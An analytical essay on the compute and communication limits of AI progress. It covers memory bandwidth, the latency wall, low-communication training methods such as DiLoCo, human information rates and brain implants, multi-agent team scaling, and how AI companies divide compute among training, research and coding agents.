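With a faster link, the two sites could exchange gradients at every step and wait only a quarter of a second each time, but this would take 64 terabits per second, or 640 links of 100 gigabits per second. If they instead exchange data once every 500 steps, and send it in the background while the chips keep calculating, 6.4 gigabits per second is enough. But the two sites' copies of the model then train separately for 500 steps at a time, which may make the finished model worse.

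### Memory bandwidth

Data also has to move within a chip, between its memory and the units that do the arithmetic. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can do about 10^15 multiplications per second, each with an addition, but it reads only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second from its main memory. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that the chip must use each byte about 300 times to keep its arithmetic units fully used. This is easy with large matrices, because multiplying two square matrices of width d takes d³ multiplications but moves only about 3d² numbers. Below a width of roughly 900, an H100's arithmetic units are idle part of the time because data doesn't arrive from memory fast enough.

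During training, a chip usually doesn't have to wait for its memory, because it processes thousands of words at once. A finished model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every parameter the model uses. An H100 takes 20 milliseconds to read 67 billion one-byte parameters from memory, but less than 0.1 milliseconds to do the multiplications for one token. A single user therefore gets at most 50 tokens per second, and if the chip serves only that user, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

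Serving about 300 conversations together would keep those units busy, since each parameter read from memory would be used for all of them. But each conversation would still get no more than 50 tokens per second. Dividing the model among more chips leaves each chip with less to read, which makes each conversation faster until communication between the chips becomes the limit.

The effect is large enough to change how companies divide their chips. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from its scores. Calculating the gradients takes twice as many FLOP as generating the attempts, but generating the attempts takes more chip time because memory limits it, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). For automated researchers, memory bandwidth mainly limits how fast each one can think. Estimates that divide a company's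 total FLOP by the FLOP one researcher needs ignore this limit, so they can overstate how many fast researchers the chips could run.

### How a run divides its work

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled how large a three-month training run can get before the chips spend too much time waiting for data. Their model searches for the fastest way to combine four methods of dividing the work.

| Method | Each chip gets | Chips communicate |
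|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A share of the training text | Once per update |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the model's layers | When results pass from one group of layers to the next |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each layer's matrices | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the specialized subnetworks in a mixture-of-experts model | In every layer |

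Large training runs combine these methods. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Erdil's plainer account of the work, gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers divided the text 64 ways and the layers and matrices eight ways each, using 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Combining methods reduces traffic because the number of chips is the product of the three factors, while the traffic from each method depends mostly on its own factor.

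Some of the work must be done in sequence, however many chips a company has. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, so a deeper model has more sequential steps. Each update also starts from the model that the last update produced. Using more text for each update (a larger batch) reduces the number of updates needed, but only up to a "critical batch size". Beyond that size, the gradient is already so precise that more text barely improves it.

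As a company adds chips, each one gets a smaller piece of every matrix. Halving all the dimensions of a piece cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so chips eventually spend more time moving numbers than multiplying them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that H100s fall below 80% of the efficiency a single chip can sustain in training runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The older A100 reaches 3 × 10^28 because Nvidia improved the H100's arithmetic speed more than its memory and links. Beyond these points, adding chips still makes training faster, but each chip does less calculation.

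### The latency wall

At a still larger scale, adding chips doesn't help at all, because even the smallest multiplication and the shortest message take time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that each matrix multiplication, including communication, takes at least nine microseconds. Each update of a 120-layer model requires four multiplications per layer, two on the way through the model and two on the way back, and all of them must run one after another. An update therefore takes at least 480 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds.

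Three months then leave time for about 1.8 billion updates. With four million tokens per batch, the model can learn from 7.2 × 10^15 tokens. A common rule for spending compute efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which allows about 360 trillion parameters. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the largest possible run is

6 × (3.6 × 10^14) × (7.2 × 10^15) ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP

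Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this limit the latency wall. It is about 40,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, companies would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in late 2027 and the latency wall in early 2032.

Both limits are rough because they depend on the square of several uncertain numbers. Doubling the batch size quadruples the maximum run, while doubling the number of layers cuts it to a quarter. The model assumes that batch size and depth grow at about the same rate, so their effects cancel out. It also assumes that chips never fail.

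The largest efficient run also scales with the square of training time, which matters if companies shorten training during a software intelligence explosion, as Eth and Davidson expect. With a fixed stock of chips, cutting training time by a factor of 90 reduces the compute used by the same factor, but it reduces the largest efficient run by a factor of 90², or 8,100. If Grok 4's training took three months, its chips could do a one-week run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the efficient limit of 1.2 × 10^26 for a run of that length. A one-day run would use about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the one-day limit. By this calculation, data movement would not prevent weekly generations of AI systems, but it would make daily ones less efficient.

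### Ways around the limits

Better hardware could raise the efficient limit, but mainly if bandwidth and latency improve together. The table gives Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's results for ordinary (dense) models, and one result that Epoch AI added after a new study of batch sizes.

| Change | Efficient up to (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Current H100 systems | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times as short | 1 × 10^29 |
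| Nvidia's fastest links between all chips, not just groups of eight | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both hardware changes | 5 × 10^31 |
| Batches that grow as one 2024 study found | 3 × 10^30 |
| Batches that grow as DeepSeek reported | 3 × 10^33 |

Larger batches raise the limit as much as very ambitious hardware improvements would, without requiring new equipment. Companies could also build wider models with fewer layers, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this would reduce performance. Training a very large model on less text would reduce the number of updates but would waste compute.

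Since the H100, communication has improved more within racks than between them. Nvidia's GB200 systems use fast links to join 72 chips in a rack, up from eight in H100 systems. But by the figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, each chip's share of the links leaving the rack is still 400 gigabits per second, although the newer chip does more than twice as much arithmetic. Training runs whose communication stays mostly within racks benefit, but traffic between racks can become a tighter bottleneck.

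The evidence on batch sizes has changed more. DeepSeek-V3 trained with batches of up to 63 million tokens, about 16 times the figure in the latency calculation. In a dense model of the same depth, that would raise the wall about 250-fold. DeepSeek-V3 itself would gain less because it is a mixture-of-experts model, for which the formula gives a lower limit at the same batch size. Epoch AI extrapolates from work by Bergsma and colleagues to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a run with 2 × 10^15 tokens. That is a long extrapolation, but even a small part of the increase would raise the wall well above any run that companies are likely to afford soon.

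### Training with rare communication

Another way to reduce traffic is to stop requiring all copies of the model to agree after every step. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy for many steps and records how much each parameter has changed. The sites average these changes and treat the result as a single large gradient for a second update rule, which also takes earlier changes into account. All sites then continue from the same updated model. According to Epoch AI's review of training over the internet, sites could go 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cut traffic 500-fold.

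Exchanging data less often can make the trained model worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares exchange schedules for training a small language model. On two machines, perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, rose from 34.1 with an exchange at every step to 35.4 with one every 128 steps and 36.4 with one every 512. On four machines, exchanging every 128 steps gave a slightly better result than exchanging at every step, so part of the difference on two machines may be due to chance.

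The quality of the trained model also falls as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data center to train an equally good model. This would be a serious handicap for a network of volunteers, but a company with a few large sites would lose much less.

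The original DiLoCo reduces total traffic but still needs a fast link during each exchange, because it sends the whole model at once. *Streaming DiLoCo*, from 2025, sends the model in fragments at different times while training continues, and compresses each number to four bits. In a later test with a two-billion-parameter model, compressing to four bits raised the error by only 0.09%, but two bits raised it by 32%.

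That test comes from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which also removed the need for sites to wait for one another. Each group of chips sends one of 24 fragments at every step, and a central program averages whatever has arrived and sends back the result. In a simulation with a five-billion-parameter model, eight data centers and one-second steps, keeping the chips calculating 95% of the time required 198 gigabits per second with conventional training and 0.84 with the new method, about 240 times less.

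The trained models did about as well on benchmarks as conventionally trained ones. The table shows average scores with eight groups of chips.

| Parameters | Text, conventional | Text, decoupled | Images, conventional | Images, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The image scores were slightly lower at every size, but the gap disappeared when the five-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens. The method did relatively better as models and training runs grew, which is encouraging for large models, but the trillion-token run took only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

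Decoupling also helps with chip failures, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left out. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million has a failure about every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a cluster, decoupled training used 88% of the available chip time productively, compared with 58% for conventional training, even when conventional training could continue without the broken chips. A company might therefore choose decoupled training even for a single site with very fast links.

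### Runs across distant sites

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, with only two to five gigabits per second between sites. Training ran at about the same speed as in one data center and more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same links. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the comparison with conventional training "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would arrange for more bandwidth in advance. The comparison with a single data center is more useful.

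Some projects train models at sites connected by the ordinary internet. By the end of 2025, the largest of these runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, at most about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. One of them, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, had 10 billion parameters. Its sites calculated for about 38 minutes, then spent seven minutes exchanging data, so they were calculating about 84% of the time. The model scored about as well as a centrally trained model with similar compute. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably won't stop these projects from growing, but they will struggle to gather enough chips to catch up with the leading companies.

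Those companies have much better links and can keep exchanging gradients at every step. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and in 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also counts an OpenAI model among the frontier models trained across several data centers. The distances are often unknown, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes about the first Gemini model, so these frontier runs are better evidence that training can span several buildings than that it can span distant regions.

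Epoch AI has estimated what a much larger run would require, using 23 sites in the eastern United States that are joined by a ring of 4,800 kilometers of fiber and draw 10 gigawatts in total. The sites would train a model with 72 trillion parameters for 100 days, using 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times as much as Grok 4's training. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, each step would take just under five seconds. To add no more than 5% to the training time, the sites would have to finish each exchange of data in a quarter of a second.

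Light in fiber takes 24 milliseconds to travel the whole ring, which leaves plenty of time to send the gradients. The gradients contain about 1.2 × 10^15 bits, so each link has to carry about six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with about $290 million for fiber and the rest for switches. That is less than 1% of its estimate for building the data centers, which excludes another $150 billion for the servers.

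The real network might cost much more. According to Transformer, the analyst Dylan Patel says Microsoft alone has signed fiber deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centers. That would still be only about 4% of Epoch AI's total for buildings and servers. If infrequent communication worked at this scale and cut traffic 100-fold, each link would need 60 terabits per second, which a single large cable could carry.

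Epoch AI's estimate assumes that engineers have already solved the problem of coordinating chips within each site, a weakness that matters more than the price of fiber. The hypothetical run is larger than the 2 × 10^28 FLOP at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect efficiency to fall. Much larger batches might solve that problem too, but the estimate shows only that spreading a run over distant sites adds little to the difficulty of doing it in one place.

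### Total compute, location or price

Bandwidth does not currently limit how much compute the world can use for AI. Companies can keep adding data centers to run separate experiments and copies of finished models, because these need few links between sites. Even a single training run could be about 40 times as large as Grok 4's before data movement made H100s noticeably less efficient.

Bandwidth also has only a modest effect on where large companies train their models. They can pay for private fiber, and Epoch AI expects them to spread their largest training runs over several sites when they cannot get enough power at one. They would still prefer a single campus, because it is simpler to run and works with any future training method, including one that needs constant communication. Groups that depend on home internet connections have far fewer training methods to choose from.

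Today, the limits on moving data mainly raise costs, because companies must pay for fast memory and links and for expensive chips that sit idle. They will also probably run out of money before they reach the latency wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a training run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices, and the latency wall is at 20 times that much computation.

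That could change if automated factories made chips very cheap. Adding links does not reduce latency, which Epoch AI finds has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of hardware performance. If chips were abundant, the number of steps that must happen in sequence could determine how quickly an AI system can train its successor.

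## Exchanging knowledge between people and between copies of an AI

Fast links let thousands of chips train one model. Better communication might also lead to a singularity more directly, if it could combine existing minds into something far more capable. Vinge called this "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone. The parts of a human mind that are hardest to build already exist, so engineers would only have to connect people more closely to computers and to each other.

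### Networks and the global brain

Vinge thought the internet was advancing faster than the other projects he listed and might bring about the singularity first. He believed that the computer systems of 1993 would have broken down under their own complexity without the help that administrators got from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He also expected ideas to spread faster as a singularity approached. When he began writing, a radical idea could take decades to become familiar. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination.

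The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and others have developed a similar idea, the "global brain". In this analogy, people and computers act as neurons, and the internet carries signals between them. Brains learn partly by strengthening the connections they use, and Heylighen proposed that the web could likewise strengthen links between pages that people often visit in succession. The whole network could then find and combine knowledge that no single member has. But the analogy gives no rate of improvement, so nobody can use it to predict whether progress would accelerate.

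Billions of people have gone online since 1993, but connecting them was not enough to start runaway growth in collective intelligence. American productivity, a rough and indirect measure of that intelligence, has shown no lasting acceleration. One possible reason is that much faster connections did not make people much faster at processing information. The internet may still prove necessary for runaway growth.

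### How fast people communicate

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages as they read translations of the same 15 short texts. They counted syllables per second, leaving out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. From large collections of written text, they then estimated how hard a typical syllable is to predict from the one before it. Multiplying the two gives a rate:

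bits per second = syllables per second × bits per syllable

CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) reports that speech conveys an average of 39 bits of information per second, with a standard deviation of about 5 across languages. Basque has 4.8 bits per syllable and Vietnamese has 8.0, but people tend to speak faster in languages with less information per syllable. A syllable with 5 bits is as hard to guess as one chosen from 32 equally likely syllables, and a syllable with 8 bits is as hard to guess as one chosen from 256.

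In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behavior conveys only about 10 bits of information per second. They count a difference in behavior only if it matters to the task, so for a typist they count which key is pressed but not how hard. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 letters a second. Because a reader can often guess the next letter of an English text, each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

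| Activity | Measurement | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Memorizing a scrambled Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorizing the order of a deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.7 seconds | 18 |
| Reading English | Published studies | 28 to 45 |
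| Recognizing objects | Published studies | 30 to 50 |

The table gives 13 bits per second for listening to speech, a third of the rate that Coupé and colleagues found for speaking. Much of this difference comes from how much context each calculation includes, because words contain less information when a listener can better predict them. Coupé and colleagues predicted each syllable only from the one before it, while the figure of one bit per letter assumes a reader who uses all the preceding text.

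The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, and some everyday activities are three to five times as fast. It also leaves out unconscious signals, such as those for standing and walking. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei says in the New York Times (2024) that including these would give a vastly higher rate, but he accepts the low figure for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for exchanging ideas.

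A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second can deliver ten million times as much information as a person uses at 10 bits per second, so even a fivefold error would be small by comparison. A faster connection would not improve the person's understanding. A network of people can still improve by helping each member find the right message, which requires good software more than bandwidth.

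### What a brain implant could add

Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink exists to solve "a bandwidth problem" between people and computers, because fingers are too slow. If he is right, an implant that reads thoughts directly would transmit them as fast as people think. Zheng and Meister call this belief the "Musk illusion". They think people feel that their inner life is much richer than anything they can express because they could think any of about a thousand things in the next second, not because they think them all at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second and could just as well use a telephone.

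Their best evidence comes from blindfolded cube-solving. Competitors study the cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it from memory, so perception and movement can be timed separately. Studying and solving take roughly equal time. If slow hands were the main obstacle, studying should take far less time than solving. Memory contests are also slow, although contestants do not have to move while they memorize.

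But none of these tasks measures thought directly. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) accepts that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings could exist, and that its size is an open question. The table gives some reason to expect a gain, since people read three to four times as fast as they type. An implant that let them write as fast as they read would be very useful, but that three- to fourfold gain would happen only once. If a researcher spends a fifth of the working day writing and talking, doing all of it instantly would raise output by at most 25%.

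Jiang also points out that "bandwidth" can refer to three things: how many neural signals an implant records, how much a computer can decode from them, and how much the user means to express. More electrodes directly increase the first and help with the second, but the third is limited by how fast the person forms and confirms intentions. The brain may activate a word that the person is only reading or decides not to say, and an implant that sent every such word would transmit more bits without communicating better. Software that predicts the user's intentions could reduce how much the user has to confirm, which would raise the limit somewhat.

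Existing devices were still slower than natural communication when Zheng and Meister reviewed them. One implant from 2021 decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and one from 2023 decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, about half the speed of a fast typist. These are great improvements for people who cannot speak. Vinge thought that a link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second. But he warned that such a connection would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes, and that "just sticking a grid" of receivers into a brain would not work.

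Sending information into the brain has proved even harder. Companies spent decades developing implants that stimulate the retina, but all the patients remained legally blind. Downloading a skill faces a different problem, which Jiang illustrates with the piano. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, so copying it into another brain would not produce the same playing. Stimulation might speed up practice but is unlikely to replace it. An implant may therefore make people several times faster at some tasks, but a runaway would require continued gains.

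### Copies that share what they learn

Copies of an AI model can share what they learn without putting it into words. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that this makes them much better than people at acquiring knowledge. A person's knowledge depends on the connections in one particular brain, so a student can only learn it slowly, by imitating what the teacher says and does. Thousands of identical copies of a digital model can study different data and average the changes in their connection strengths, as they do in large training runs, so every copy learns from all the data.

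At 39 bits per second, a three-second spoken sentence carries a little over a hundred bits. A model with a trillion parameters contains at least a trillion bits, even if each parameter takes only one, so a full exchange between copies transfers about ten billion times as many bits as the sentence.

But few of those bits are new knowledge. Suppose the copies process four million tokens of text between exchanges. At about four letters per token and one bit per letter, the text contains some 16 million bits. The changes calculated from it take up 16 trillion bits at two bytes per parameter, a million times as much. They cannot contain more new information than the text, because any copy could have calculated them from it. Averaging is mainly a way to share computing work, since it saves each copy from repeating the others' calculations. The comparison with a sentence therefore greatly exaggerates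 how much the copies learn from each other.

The saving is still very valuable. Hinton says that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, and a rough calculation supports him. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in about 3 × 10^10 bits in a hundred years. The open model Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 6 × 10^13 bits, about 2,000 times as much. Neither the model nor the person would remember all of it.

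The copies also have to stay compatible. Averaging works because they start from the same model, so a given parameter has much the same role in each. Two models trained separately from different random starting points can store the same knowledge in different parameters, and averaging them usually produces a model that performs badly. Even copies with a common origin can become incompatible if they exchange changes too rarely.

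In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown quotes Hinton as saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." This describes training well, but not how most chatbots work after release. Companies generally keep a released model's parameters fixed until they publish a new version. If a copy works out how to fix a program during a conversation, the discovery stays in that conversation unless somebody saves it as text or uses it in later training. Companies probably keep the parameters fixed partly out of caution, since a change learned from one customer would reach all the other customers, along with any mistakes or private information in it.

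Bandwidth does not prevent companies from updating their models more often. A complete set of changes to even a trillion-parameter model takes only minutes to send over a fast link. If researchers found a reliable way for models to learn from the work they do, companies could pool the results of millions of copies every day. That would spread discoveries very quickly, but the copies would still have to make them.

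### When more AI agents help

For now, copies of a model that work together mostly exchange messages in ordinary language, much as people do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such teams outperform a single agent. It compared four kinds of team with a single agent in 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Each team had about the same computing budget as the single agent, to separate the benefit of dividing the work from that of adding compute.

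The table shows how two kinds of team changed the success rate. In the first, independent agents work alone and a program combines their answers. In the second, one agent assigns the work and checks the results.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | 0% |
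| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Working on a command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

The change averaged −0.3% over all tasks and kinds of team. Teams helped most where the work divided naturally. In financial analysis, for example, one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent crafted an object in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and making the object. A team split these steps among three agents, two of which had nothing useful to do, and spent much of its budget on messages about the job.

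Letting the agents talk directly to each other gave the best results on the web and office tasks, with gains of 9% and 6%. But talking used extra tokens, and teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many as a single agent for the same performance, depending on their design. The number of turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling the size of a team about tripled the number of turns. On a fixed budget, this largely limited teams to three or four agents.

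Copies of one model begin with the same knowledge, but each sees different things during a task. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which the agents' views of the situation overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. A single agent can use its whole history, but members of a team must compress theirs into short messages. Copies therefore face the same problem of slow communication as people, even though their parameters are identical.

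Teams also helped less when a single agent already did well, and once its success rate exceeded about 45%, adding agents tended to make the result worse. This pattern has exceptions, such as the small gain on office tasks, and the statistical model behind it explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance. Still, the model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations that the researchers had held back for testing.

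*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17-fold, compared with about four-fold for agents with a coordinator. The 17-fold figure is an estimate of how errors spread through the agents' working records. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent did.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a review of earlier work, reports a similar pattern for larger groups. Several studies found that gains level off or turn into losses as the number of agents grows, because of repeated work, too little variety and the growing effort of coordination. If every agent talks to every other, ten agents form 45 pairs and a thousand form about 500,000.

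These results are a reason not to assume that a million automated researchers would make progress a million times as fast. Growth models include the parameter λ for duplicated work for the same reason. But the results are weaker evidence about the most capable AI. The newest models that Kim and colleagues tested date from 2025, the teams had at most four members, and most of the tasks were far shorter than a research project. Much of research also divides well, since different agents can test different ideas. And because the budget was fixed, the experiment did not count the time a team might save by working in parallel, which could matter a great deal to a company that wants results quickly.

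### Group size and connections among people

Experiments with people suggest that larger groups are also better at preserving and improving skills, an advantage that short tasks might not reveal. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people play a computer game in which they designed an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net and could learn from one another's attempts. Larger groups lost less of what they knew, improved on existing designs more often and were more likely to retain both skills. A bigger group is more likely to include somebody who copies a difficult design correctly or improves it by luck or skill.

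More connections are not always better, though. In 2016, Derex and Robert Boyd compared equal-sized groups in which people could learn from all the other members or only some of them. In the fully connected groups, people quickly copied the most successful member, and the other approaches disappeared. The partly connected groups kept a wider range of solutions and combined them into complex ones that the fully connected groups never found.

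Copies of an AI may be especially prone to this problem, because they start out alike and tend to try the same things. Averaging their parameters at every step would remove any differences that had developed. A company could instead let groups of copies work separately for a while and pool their results later, which would also need less bandwidth. The human experiments involved small groups and short games, so they give little guidance on how long to keep the groups apart or how many copies to put in each.

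## How AI companies use their hardware and what limits the supply

An AI company divides its chips among training, experiments, automated researchers and paying customers, and this split is a clue to what the company finds scarce. A few companies have recently had to disclose part of their split in order to sell shares to the public.

### What the companies spend their compute on

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives similar estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published their research spending when they listed on the Hong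 Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The totals for the Chinese companies come from their own accounts, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs, using the FLOP each model probably needed and a range of assumptions about rental prices and chip efficiency. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

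The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Chips used for experiments are idle more of the time, between runs or after a job fails, so each dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. If a dollar spent on experiments bought half as many operations as a dollar spent on final runs, final runs would still make up only about 18% of OpenAI's research FLOP.

A company that already knew which methods would work at full scale would have little reason to spend nine dollars on exploration for every dollar it spends on the final run. Companies lack this knowledge and run experiments to get it. Their large budgets for experiments show that the experiments are worth the money today, but not how well labor can replace compute. A company with a million automated researchers might still find substitutes for experiments.

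Anthropic's accounts are more recent, from a prospectus it filed in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the prospectus to estimate the division of compute below.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
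| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Anthropic says its customers consistently wanted more compute than it had. In the first half of 2026, it took in almost seven dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute to serve them. It still kept about two-thirds of its compute for its own use, and that part of the budget grew fivefold in a year. So Anthropic was probably turning away profitable business to do research.

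That is fairly strong evidence that the company highly values research compute, but weaker evidence that the compute speeds up its research, since a company may have to spend heavily just to keep up with competitors.

Talent is scarce too. Anthropic's staff grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, while its compute costs for the first nine months rose by 329%. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* cites pay packages of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars as a sign that the laboratories are short of talent. Such pay can make sense for someone who helps to direct a huge stock of chips, because more compute can make talent more valuable, and vice versa. For example, a researcher whose judgment made a $5 billion annual budget 5% more productive would be worth $250 million a year.

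### Chips for automated researchers

The use of chips to run AI coding assistants has grown much faster than either budget. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports the hundredfold rise mentioned in an earlier section, which took place over the six months to July 2026. This rise is in a share, which cannot exceed 100%, so the share must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI has not published its present level.

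OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median member of the research organization used more than $600 of coding agents a day at OpenAI's public prices. The top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that would be more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per person. The agents' combined running time overtook the researchers' working time only in June, and by August it was 3.1 times as long. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the spending has recently doubled about once a month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend can't last long.

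Any chip that runs a coding agent could have run an experiment instead. If OpenAI is allocating its chips sensibly, its managers must have thought, at least at first, that researchers needed help with code more than they needed more experiments. This counts against experimental compute having already been the only bottleneck. But the argument is strongest for the first few percent of the computing budget, and people may also use agents heavily because they are new and free to the user.

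In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work that the company analyzed. Chips assigned to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline, which suggests that OpenAI's researchers had plenty of other experiments to run. It is less clear whether those experiments were nearly as valuable as the work on Astra.

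### Whether research is going faster

OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI now writes most of their code. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has put the share at 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*. Anthropic has published more detail, much of it in *When AI builds itself*.

| Anthropic's measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
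| Share of new code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much in spring 2026 |
| Research and development work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| Speedup of a small model's training code | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 |
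| Claude's next research step judged better than the person's | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 |

Here, "leads" is the second-highest level on a scale by Epoch AI, and it means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the figure on Slack messages and other internal records, and that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that letting AI rate AI's work is risky, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes.

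For the comparison of research steps, Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, so the 64% figure does not measure how often Claude beats people at ordinary decisions. The rise in the figure since November is more informative than the figure itself.

None of these figures measures how fast AI improves. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned somebody to them for that long, so it did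 not gain four years of research.

More code also does little for a team that is waiting for chips. Suppose a team writes the code for 20 experiments a week and has enough chips to run 25. If agents make the coding eight times as fast, the team can prepare 160 experiments but still run only 25, which is 25% more than before. It could also choose the best 25 of the 160, but how much that would help depends on how well anyone can tell a good idea from a bad one before testing it.

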